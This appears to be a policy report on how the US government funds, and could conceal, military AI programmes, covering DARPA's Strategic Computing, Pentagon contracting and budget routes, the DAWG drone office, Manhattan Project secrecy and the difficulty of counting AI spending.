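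DARPA spent roughly an extra $1 billion over ten years, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). Its self-driving vehicle could eventually follow a road slowly, but shadows and changes in the light caused it problems. Much of the software relied on rules that experts had supplied by hand, and it failed in situations the rules did not cover. DARPA never achieved machine intelligence, but it did get faster parallel computers and helped to fund early research on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University.

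This is good evidence that money can't buy a technology nobody knows how to build, but it is weaker evidence about AI today, because companies have found that training larger models with more computing power usually makes them more capable. A government could copy that method or hire people who know it. The comparison still seems apt for machines that could fully replace soldiers, because nobody has shown how to build those reliably.

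Strategic Computing also had a public name, a published plan and money from Congress. It shows that a defence agency can waste money on AI, but because the programme was public, we can't use it to judge whether an agency could hide such spending.

### Buying, lending and commandeering

The comparison in the table treats the government as just another investor. Governments can also get private companies to work for them, and much of the cost never appears as AI spending.

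The simplest way for a government to fund a dangerous AI programme is to sign a contract with a company. In fiscal 2022 the Pentagon committed $415 billion to contracts, about half its budget, according to *Booming Military Spending on AI is a Windfall for Tech* (Chen, Park and Pasternack, 2025). A government that buys access to a company's model pays only a fraction of what the model cost to develop, because investors and other customers cover the rest.

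The Pentagon can also lend money to AI companies. *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, which builds AI data centres and works with Google and Anthropic. The loan would strengthen the American supply chain for data centres and their parts. The Pentagon office involved can provide over $200 billion in financing in the coming years, and can sometimes take a stake in the companies it finances.

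Land and electricity are scarce too, and governments control a lot of both. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Army has offered commercial developers land at nine bases, provided they also build power plants. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary is helping to decide which AI company gets the government-controlled power at a federally owned site in Ohio, where OpenAI hopes to lease a data centre campus. Officials can influence AI companies by deciding which of them gets electricity, without spending anything.

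The US government can also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the President require companies to fill government orders ahead of everyone else's. The government used the law over 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Berg and Ho think it could do so again to secure electricity for an AI project.

Chen and colleagues argue that influence runs from companies to governments instead. They expect AI companies to escape oversight and use public power for private profit as they make themselves essential to national defence. This may well be true of contracts, but it is harder to believe about commandeering. Influence could also run in both directions, with officials getting the AI they want while companies get protection from regulators, and the public would have less say over both.

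The most forceful of these methods are the hardest to hide. If the government seized a large share of the country's AI chips, customers would lose service, investors would ask why and the companies might sue. A contract for a model without its usual safeguards would be much easier to hide.

### How large a national project could be

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out if the government started the project, companies pooled their computing power, and money and political support were plentiful.

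In their first calculation, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years, a fifth of it on things other than hardware. The computing power that chips provide per dollar rises by 30% a year. The project then runs all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, which gives about 1.2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations.

The second calculation extrapolates Nvidia's sales of AI chips in the United States. It gives the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023. Together, these chips could do about 3 × 10^29 operations in the same 100 days. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and 500 times as many as the largest training run had used as of July 2025.

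Electricity was less of an obstacle than it might seem. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but energy companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027.

Berg and Ho neither predicted nor recommended this. They point out that a war over Taiwan could cut off chip supplies, and that developers need time for test runs before attempting anything so large. Huge government orders would also push up prices. Their date now looks out of reach, because the calculation depends on three years of heavy spending and Congress had approved nothing on that scale by early December 2026.

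The more useful result is that pooling existing American computing power in one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much as it would otherwise have, and would probably bring progress forward by about a year. Private investment has since grown so much that the four companies plan to spend three times the Apollo benchmark in 2026. A government could not match that with 5% of its defence budget, but it might not have to if it could decide what the companies' chips were used for.

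### Proposals for a state-run project

The best-known call for such a project came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins by recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for government orders. The recommendation does not give a price.

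Cleveland (2024) noted in her *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* that the commissioners approved the report unanimously. A year later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opened with a different proposal, a plan to combine the agencies that handle export controls and sanctions.

Supporters of government involvement worry most about spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. If AI decides who wins the next war, leaving it where foreign spies can reach it looks reckless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a government takeover in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected officials to start seriously asking around 2026 or 2027 whether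 they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* finds his premises about rapid progress and military importance believable, but disputes that they must lead to a takeover, since a government can often get the technology it needs from a supplier.

One argument against a national project is that China might sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a scenario in which the United States tries to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every cognitive task, in a desert compound that satellites could easily see. China would fear that the project might succeed and leave it at America's mercy, or that the Americans would lose control of what they had built. Either fear would give China a reason to sabotage the project before it finished. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage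 already restrains both countries, and call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A missile strike on American soil seems unlikely, given how the United States might respond. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage seem more plausible. But these threats can deter a project only if rivals know what it is doing. If a government hid a dangerous programme in an ordinary commercial data centre, foreign governments might know as little about it as its own voters do.

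Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, very tentatively, that merging the West's AGI projects would probably do more harm than good. The merged project would have more computing power, but added bureaucracy and weaker competition could cancel out that benefit. China might speed up its own AI development in response. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause when safety required it.

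Forethought is also unsure whether a single project would be safer from spies, since it would attract more serious attacks and attract them earlier.

Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good models widely to survive, whereas a monopoly would share its models only if rules required it to. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project became very powerful. This is the most persuasive part of the case because it does not depend on guessing how China would react. Designing the project well would help, but the government could later change the design.

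An international project is another possibility, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tries to work out the details. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have shown less interest in an international project than in a national one.

### Secrecy, rivalry and safety

A state that believes it is in a race may accept risks it would otherwise reject. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials could tolerate a chance of more than 10% of losing control of an AI system to avoid falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Compton's caution on a secret wartime weapon shows that secrecy and urgency don't always make people careless. But the physicists could calculate their risk, while nobody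 can yet calculate the risk of losing control of a very capable AI.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. Rival companies have reasons to examine one another's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, but they would have little chance to examine a classified model.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how dangerous a state-funded programme can become. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medicines. Its scientists worked on turning anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later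 said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was hiding a similar programme.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

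Most of the argument's premises were true here. A state used its security budget to pay for a weapon it had publicly promised not to build, kept the programme going for almost two decades and lied about a fatal accident. Thousands of people shared the secret, but it did not leak quickly because many of the staff knew only their own part of the work and talking was very dangerous.

A democracy would find it harder to keep such a secret for so long, because Soviet leaders did not have to face a free press, independent courts or a legislature that could cut off the money. A frontier AI project also needs far more electricity than a vaccine factory, so it would be difficult to build one entirely in secret. But the Soviet disguise worked because the same equipment can make medicines or weapons. A data centre can also be used for harmless or dangerous work, so inspectors could count every chip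 in the building and still not know what its owners were training.

### Would the public object?

The argument ends with a programme the public would reject, but voters might well approve of military AI. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a national superintelligence project, still think armed forces increasingly need AI-enabled weapons to stay strong. If cheap drones can sink an invasion fleet, a government may decide not to send one. Better targeting could also spare civilians in a war.

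Deterrence is hard to prove because an attack that never happens leaves little evidence. The best evidence would come from the rival government, such as records showing that it dropped a plan because it feared AI weapons. A change in its military deployments soon after the weapons were introduced would be weaker evidence, and war games weaker still, because players' mistakes have no real consequences. Researchers would also need to check whether some AI weapons make war more likely. For example, a system that could find a rival's nuclear submarines might frighten that rival into striking first.

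Claims about civilian harm are easier to test. Investigators could compare how many civilians were killed in strikes planned with and without AI, against similar targets and under the same rules. They would need access to military records, and preferably should not work for the armed force they are studying.

Instead, the public mostly has reports of individual failures. Wilkins, summarising earlier news reports, writes that officials' reliance on AI led to a US strike on an elementary school in southern Iran that killed over a hundred people. Chen and colleagues mention Lavender, an Israeli program that reportedly marked nearly 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants without anyone checking that they were. If these accounts are accurate, they are strong evidence that AI targeting can go terribly wrong when people trust it too much. They do not show whether staff working without AI would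 have killed fewer civilians.

Deterrence is also a better argument for open programmes than for secret ones, because a weapon can only deter a rival that knows about it. The Soviet Union's germ weapons could not deter anyone while Moscow denied having them. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that the programme cost billions of roubles and added nothing to the country's security. A government can announce that a weapon exists and show that it works without publishing the design.

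## How defence money is moved into AI weapons

The Pentagon's new drone office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress to give the office $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. An increase that large needs a new law, but officials can move smaller sums with the agreement of far fewer people.

| Route | Who must agree | Usual speed | Main limit |
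|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget request | President, House majority, usually 60 senators | About two years from first plans | Stopgap laws block new programmes |
| Reconciliation | President, House majority, Senate majority | Several months | In practice, one party must control both chambers |
| Reprogramming and transfers | Pentagon, White House budget office and, by custom, the defence committees | Weeks to months | Congress caps transfers each year |
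| Emergency supplemental | President, House majority, usually 60 senators | Three weeks to six months in recent cases | Congress must accept that there is an emergency |
| Other transaction agreement | Pentagon officials and a company | Two or three months | Congress must already have provided the money |

### The yearly request and its exceptions

The Pentagon starts work on a budget about two years before the money arrives, which is a long time for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Stopgap funding laws add to the delay because they don't fund new programmes.

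The White House can ask Congress to write exceptions, known as anomalies, into a stopgap funding bill. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the White House's November 2026 list covered 22 Pentagon programmes, including missile defence, a new class of battleship and counter-drone systems. Congress still has to vote for these exceptions, but few members would shut down the government to block one counter-drone programme.

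### Reconciliation

Both chambers must first adopt a budget blueprint that sets how much particular committees may spend. The committees then write the bill, and senators can force a long series of votes on amendments. Congress adopted the blueprint in April 2025, and the President signed the bill on 4 July.

Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that has no real effect on the budget, and it is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Congress can therefore use reconciliation to give the Pentagon billions for drones much more easily than to restrict what the drones may do. Those restrictions usually go in the NDAA.

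Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said that reconciliation money is flexible partly because the department has more choice about when to commit it, and that the department tries to use it for fast-changing technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee objected in the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it, a slower pace than with ordinary appropriations. This may partly reflect the freedom to wait that Hurst valued, but it undermines the argument that AI weapons need reconciliation money to move quickly.

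### Reprogramming and transfers

Officials can also reprogramme money that Congress has provided, which means using it for a different defence purpose. Moving it from one account to another, for instance from Army fuel to Air Force drones, is a transfer and counts towards a yearly cap.

Congress sets the general cap in its appropriations laws, at $6 billion for fiscal 2024 and $8 billion for fiscal 2025. The money has to go to a more urgent military need that the Pentagon did not foresee, and it can't go to anything Congress has refused to fund. Eight billion dollars is about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. It is far less than the DAWG request, but 35 times what the office received in fiscal 2026.

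Officials can move small sums within an account without asking Congress. In early 2024 the usual threshold was $15 million. For larger moves, the Pentagon asks the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, and by custom it drops the plan if any of them objects.

This custom is weaker than a law. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot veto executive decisions without passing a new law, so a committee's refusal does not legally bind the Pentagon. In 2019 the Pentagon transferred $2.5 billion towards a wall on the Mexican border even though House committees had objected. Opponents sued, but the Supreme Court allowed the spending to continue during the case. But committees can retaliate by lowering the next year's cap, which gives the Pentagon a good reason not to defy them often.

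Whether the Pentagon needs approval to move money also depends on how finely Congress divides the budget. Moving $1 billion between flying drones and underwater drones requires the committees' approval if the two have separate budget lines, but the Pentagon can do it by itself if they share one.

### Emergency supplementals

A supplemental is an extra appropriation outside the yearly cycle, usually for a war or a disaster. It needs the same votes as an ordinary appropriation, but Congress can move faster in a crisis. In 2022 Congress passed about $40 billion in aid related to Ukraine roughly three weeks after President Biden asked for it. His next large request, in October 2023, took six months to get through Congress.

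In 2026 the White House asked for a $67 billion supplemental for military operations against Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service, Pentagon officials said the supplemental could include weapons that were also in the fiscal 2027 budget request. A war supplemental can therefore fund a weapon that the ordinary budget leaves out. Congress adjourned before the November elections without passing the supplemental, which Legal 500 noted would need some Democratic support in the Senate.

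### Other transaction agreements

After Congress provides money, the Pentagon must still make a deal with a company. Ordinary contracts follow detailed federal purchasing rules. An "other transaction agreement" is a binding deal that is exempt from most of those rules. Congress created it to attract companies that do not normally work for the government. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's AI office used such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, to order prototypes from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

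The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, aims to sign these agreements within 60 to 90 days. If companies competed for the prototype and it succeeds, the Pentagon can order full production from the winner without another competition, even if that order is far larger than the prototype agreement.

In 2018, the Pentagon tried to follow a cloud-computing prototype with a production deal worth up to $950 million. It cut the deal to $65 million after criticism. Congress's auditor, the GAO, then upheld a complaint from Oracle, a rival supplier, because the Army had awarded the deal without meeting the law's conditions for skipping a competition.

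The agreements do not provide funding, so they do not help an official whose programme Congress has refused to fund. They matter more when Congress has approved a large sum with a vague description, because officials can then quickly choose the supplier and the terms.

### A fund that would not need Congress again

The Pentagon also wants to make investments that could pay for later ones. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which could invest in AI hardware, energy and many other industries. Congress would provide money once, and the fund would then be financed by its returns and the proceeds from government assets, without further appropriations.

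A billion dollars is small by AI standards, and the fund would invest in companies and infrastructure, not buy weapons. But its design would remove the yearly vote that lets Congress change its mind. If the fund grew, officials could support an AI supplier that a later Congress did not want to support. Congress could still pass a law to stop them, but the president could veto it.

### From Replicator to DAWG

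DAWG grew out of Replicator, a programme that Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. It was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, mainly to deter China in the Pacific. Many cheap drones may be more useful than one expensive aircraft that an enemy can shoot down.

Replicator had no budget of its own when Hicks announced it. The Pentagon planned to spend about $500 million in the first year, roughly $300 million of it from reprogramming and $200 million from the yearly appropriation. Reprogramming let officials start a major autonomous weapons programme before it had gone through a normal budget cycle, although the defence committees knew about it. According to press reports, the programme had delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands by the August 2025 deadline.

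DAWG then absorbed Replicator. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described DAWG as a little-known office that works with American commandos to test drones, and said its proposed increase might be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. Of the $54.6 billion sought for DAWG, about $1 billion was in the ordinary budget request and the other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, where the Pentagon labelled it "Drone Dominance".

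| Use of the $53.6 billion | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defending more than 250 sites against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supply sites, containers and transport | 13.5 | 25% |
| Software that lets autonomous systems work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Staff, training and exercises | 4.3 | 8% |

Less than a third of the $54.6 billion request would buy uncrewed systems, and over a quarter would pay for defences against them. Describing it as "$54.6 billion for autonomous weapons" therefore makes the request sound much more extreme than it is.

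The $4.5 billion for software is a smaller sum but matters more for the concentration of power. It includes "intent-based tasking", which presumably means a commander states a goal and the machines work out how to achieve it. If this works well, a few people could command a very large force.

The Pentagon asked for all of DAWG's money as research and development funding. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the Pentagon's forces and budget, told reporters that research money can buy equipment, but typically not in large lots. That limit is hard to reconcile with spending $16.9 billion on enough uncrewed systems to create what the budget overview calls "operational mass". Treating such a purchase as research would weaken the distinction Congress makes between testing a weapon and buying it in bulk.

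Some of the $46 billion requested for AI infrastructure would pay for computing centres near military headquarters abroad and portable units in containers. The overview also confirms the $2.4 billion for classified "AI-Enabled Deterrence" that RIA Novosti reported. The only public description is that the money "will accelerate disruptive capabilities".

### The fight over fiscal 2027

Members of the President's party doubted the plan early on. In June 2026 the Republican senators Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, two of the most senior appropriators, said another reconciliation bill with defence money was unlikely to pass, according to *'Not an option': Top Senate defense appropriator says third reconciliation bill unlikely* (Insinna, 2026). Republicans had already used reconciliation in 2025 and again in 2026 to fund immigration enforcement.

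That month the armed services committees approved their versions of the NDAA. Both versions authorised about $1.15 trillion and left out the $350 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The omission did not block the request, because reconciliation money does not have to be authorised in the NDAA. But the same two committees would have to write the defence part of a reconciliation bill, and they had not yet committed to the full amount.

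The House committee had approved its NDAA by 44 votes to 12, but the full House passed it by only 216 to 212, as Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reported. The House passed the blueprint with $60 billion for defence on the same day. Even if all of that money had gone to new technology, it would not have covered the $102.5 billion the Pentagon wanted for AI and autonomous systems.

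Republicans had reason to hurry after the Democrats' November victory, because control of both chambers would change hands on 3 January. Their Senate leader, John Thune, argued for acting quickly because "we're running out of everything". Some Republicans also feared that Democrats would refuse defence money because they opposed the war with Iran. But Thune called it an "open question" whether his party had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. The Senate had three working weeks left, and Republicans were also considering a deal with Democrats through ordinary appropriations.

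Chris Coons, the Democrat in line to lead the Senate's defence appropriators, predicted that the final bill would be "closer to a trillion than $1.5 [trillion]" and would almost certainly come in the new Congress, according to VoteWiser's *Christopher Coons*, a page of news reports about the senator. In early December, the House and Senate still had not agreed on the total.

Once the Democrats take over, Republicans won't be able to pass a reconciliation bill without them. The Democrats won't be able to dictate the budget either, since the President can veto it and Republican senators can block an ordinary spending bill. The two parties will probably bargain over discretionary money, which would give both some say over AI weapons.

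### If reconciliation fails

DAWG would lose about 98% of its requested money if Congress passed no reconciliation bill and moved none of that money into the ordinary budget. The House Appropriations Committee approved the $1 billion requested for DAWG in the ordinary budget, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In November, Senate appropriators proposed more.

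| Outcome | Money for DAWG | Compared with fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap for the whole year | About $0.2 billion | About the same |
| House committee's bill | $1 billion | 4 times |
| Senate committee's draft | $3 billion or $4 billion | 13 or 18 times |
| Full request | $54.6 billion | 242 times |

The Senate figure is uncertain because *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft, calls the $3 billion "additional", which could mean it is on top of the $1 billion already requested. The draft would provide a total of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including $2 billion for a task force that defends against drones.

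The draft would also spread the $3 billion across the armed services. DAWG might still influence what they bought, but it would not control a single large fund. Spreading the money might slow purchases and lead to incompatible drones, but it would also keep more people involved in decisions about autonomous weapons, which is a worthwhile protection against the concentration of power.

The plan for government-owned AI computing would do worse. New multiyear missile contracts, missile defence and F-35 fighter jets seem to account for about $56 billion of the nearly $69 billion that the Senate committee moved into its ordinary bill. Even if all the rest went to AI infrastructure, the plan would still lack more than two thirds of its $46 billion.

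A smaller budget could delay an automated army but still increase autonomous weapons' share of spending and make them a larger part of the army. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that without reconciliation funds the department might put cheap autonomous weapons ahead of more sophisticated, expensive systems, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds*. He also expected the department to buy less and move more slowly.

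### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon also wants a permanent military command for these weapons. Its plan, Project Agincourt, dates from 30 September 2026 and would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime.

American combatant commands normally use weapons that the Army, Navy, Air Force and other services have bought. The commands tell the services what they need, and the services decide what to develop. Special Operations Command is an exception, because Congress gave it its own budget and purchasing powers in the 1980s. Cyber Command gained direct control over much of its budget in 2024.

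The new command would follow this second model. A 3 December memo set an October 2027 deadline and described plans to ask Congress for "acquisition and service-like authorities", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. With those powers, one commander could decide which autonomous weapons were needed, buy them and direct their use.

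There is a reasonable military case for letting one command both buy and operate autonomous weapons. Air forces led by pilots may be slow to buy pilotless aircraft, and drones from different services need to work together. Special Operations Command shows that a combatant command can buy its own equipment and remain under civilian control. But autonomous weapons could replace far more soldiers than commando equipment does, so combining purchasing and command is riskier for them.

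The President can create a combatant command without a new law, but only Congress can give it money and new purchasing powers. The Senate must also confirm the commander. The Pentagon plans to name its nominee by early January, so the confirmation vote will probably take place under the incoming Democratic majority. The Senate committee's version of the NDAA would authorise a command for autonomous systems, but Defense Daily reported that support for including it in the final law looked weak.

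### How the Manhattan Project hid its money

The United States has hidden the cost of a huge weapons programme from most of Congress before. In June 1942 the scientists and officials behind the atomic bomb expected to spend about $85 million, and by December they expected to spend $400 million. By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. *The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, describes how the Army paid for it.

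At first the Army paid for the Manhattan Project from large wartime accounts with vague purposes, such as "expediting production". Congress had voted for this money without knowing that some of it would fund an atomic bomb. The project cost less than 1% of US spending on the war, which made it easier to hide.

By 1944 the project needed too much money for this to continue. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues told three leaders of the House about the bomb. One of the leaders, Joseph Martin, later recalled that Stimson's group asked for another $1.6 billion. In June officials told four senators. These seven legislators helped get the money through Congress without explaining it to the other members.

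The Army also persuaded investigators not to examine the project. Senator Harry Truman led a committee that looked for waste in war spending, and in 1943 it began asking about the project's factories. Stimson asked him to stop, and Truman agreed. He learned the full details only after he became president in April 1945. Other members of Congress grew impatient, and in May 1945 the Army let five representatives tour the site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

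Current law still allows parts of this. Congress now divides research money into hundreds of separate lines and expects the Pentagon to tell its committees before starting a new programme, so an official would find it harder to take money quietly from a general account. But Congress can still approve broad sums. The fiscal 2027 reconciliation request would put $100.5 billion into a single research account for defence-wide programmes, though with separate lines inside it.

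Officials can also still limit the most sensitive details to a few legislators. For some secret programmes, the Secretary of Defense may inform only eight people, the chair and the senior minority member of each of the four defence committees. The main difference from the 1940s is that the law now requires the Secretary to tell those eight, whereas officials spent heavily on the Manhattan Project for more than a year before telling any congressional leaders.

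A legislator could still drop an investigation, as Truman did, but the GAO, the Pentagon's inspector general and the intelligence committees could now also investigate a secret programme. A programme as expensive as the Manhattan Project would also be hard to fund through transfers, because that project's cost in today's dollars is more than four times the transfer cap for fiscal 2025. A successor would need either a vaguely described account or the help of a few powerful members of Congress.

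## How military AI spending is counted, and what stays secret

Published figures for US military spending on AI differ by a factor of about a hundred. Fortune (2024) searched contract records and found roughly $700 million in AI contracts over two years at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has published a figure of $75 billion.

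These figures measure different things, so they can't be checked against one another. This makes hidden programmes harder to detect, because a legislator who does not know how much the Pentagon normally spends on AI is unlikely to notice an extra billion dollars.

### Why there is no single total

The Pentagon's budget has separate accounts for research, procurement and day-to-day operations, and AI appears in all of them. For example, the Department of War describes its fiscal 2027 request for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" as one $102.5 billion package, but the line-by-line table at the back of the same document divides it as follows.

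| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Type of account | Name of the budget line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and related spending | 53.6 | Research | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
| AI infrastructure | 29.5 | Procurement | Major Equipment, OSD |
| AI infrastructure | 12.3 | Operations | Defense Information Systems Agency |
| AI infrastructure | 4.2 | Procurement | Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure |
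| "AI-Enabled Deterrence" | 2.4 | Research | Multi-Domain Joint Operations |
| AI "Pace Setting Projects" | 0.5 | Research | Alpha-1 Development Activities |

Only one of the six budget lines has "artificial intelligence" in its name. Searching the names for that phrase would find $4.2 billion, less than a tenth of the $48.9 billion that the Pentagon labels as AI in this package. The largest AI item is in a line called "Major Equipment, OSD" (the Office of the Secretary of Defense), which would also hold the $1 billion for the Pentagon's planned investment fund.

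Estimates of military AI spending also depend on how AI is defined. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy defined it as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, which could cover anything from an autopilot to a chatbot. Even with an agreed definition, analysts have to decide how much of a product's price to count. Suppose a drone costs $100,000, of which $10,000 is for software that recognises targets. A budget that buys 10,000 of these drones includes $1 billion of AI spending if analysts count the whole drone, or $100 million if they count only the software.

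Many agencies also rent AI instead of buying it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that some buy software as a product, while others pay a company to provide AI capabilities and results continuously. A rented model may appear in the accounts as an ordinary service contract. Companies also sometimes brought AI to agencies that had not asked for it, presumably in some cases as new features in software the agencies already used. In those cases, the agency would not have requested money for AI, so a search of budget requests would not find it.

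Congress has tried to make software easier to fund by letting some programmes pay for development, purchase and upkeep from a single research category. The Pentagon requested only $2.0 billion for this category in fiscal 2027, or 0.6% of its research request, which limits how much AI spending could appear there.

### Reading the budget documents

The most direct way to count AI spending is to add up the relevant lines in the documents that the Pentagon sends to Congress with its budget request. These documents are official and detailed, and anyone can repeat the count.

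One weakness of tracking budget lines by name is that they can appear or disappear from year to year. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists the Pentagon's research programmes, includes three Army lines with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their names. Together they received $68 million in fiscal 2026, but the Army requested nothing for any of them for fiscal 2027. The work may have ended or moved into programmes with other names, and the table does not explain which. An analyst who tracked only these lines could therefore wrongly conclude that the Army was giving up AI research.

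The Pentagon's own totals are also hard to compare from year to year. Ayoub collected the AI figures it announced with each budget request:

| Fiscal year | AI request, billions of dollars | Other figures the Pentagon gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.9 | 3.7 for autonomy |
| 2021 | 0.9 | 1.7 for autonomy, 0.8 for cloud computing |
| 2022 | 0.9 | None |
| 2023 | 1.1 | None |
| 2024 | 1.8 | 1.4 for command networks |
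| 2025 | 1.8 | 1.4 for command networks |
| 2026 | No general figure | 13.4 for autonomy, 0.2 for automating audits |

The White House then gave a figure of $58.5 billion for AI and command networks in fiscal 2027. On paper, that is about 18 times the two comparable figures for 2025 combined. Much of the increase is a real request for data centres and chips, but nobody can work out exactly how much, because there is no general figure for 2026 and the 2027 figure covers a different category.

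The autonomy figures have a similar problem. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that a senior official called the fiscal 2026 request the first to give autonomy its own category, yet Ayoub lists autonomy figures for 2020 and 2021. About $12 billion of the $13.4 billion requested was for uncrewed aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, some of them remotely operated, so the figure includes many things that aren't AI. It also leaves out AI that forecasts repairs, finds shortages in supply chains or analyses intelligence.

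Analysts can also undercount AI spending by leaving out some budget accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) covers research and procurement but excludes operations, personnel, construction and classified funding. That is sensible for a report about weapons funding, but an AI count with the same scope would miss the $12.3 billion of AI infrastructure in the operations accounts.

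Reconciliation money is harder to follow than ordinary appropriations, for which Congress publishes a statement connecting the money to individual budget lines. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 reconciliation law had no such statement, and that it funded some broad purposes as well as specific weapons. The Pentagon published a spending plan that assigned the money to budget lines, including $65.5 billion for research, but only after Congress had passed the law.

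The documents also contain mistakes. According to a footnote in the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit P-1* (2026), another budget document understates the reconciliation request for Army missiles by $5.758 billion. The Pentagon sought exactly that amount for one batch of missile interceptors, so someone may have left out a line. The error was more than three times the Pentagon's total AI request for fiscal 2025.

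### Searching contracts for "AI"

Another method is to add up government contracts. The think tank Brookings searched five years of federal contracts for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It found 663 contracts, but only 504 gave a dollar value, so any total would leave out almost a quarter of them. In a later count, Brookings found 472 such contracts from 2022.

Contract searches clearly show who the buyers and sellers are. Brookings found that over 95% of the spending labelled as AI was for professional, scientific and technical services, and that the Pentagon accounted for nearly 90% of the contract value in that category. Most vendors had just one contract. Fortune's search found about 323 companies working on AI for the Pentagon, and both their number and the total value of their contracts were up 20% from 2021 and 2022.

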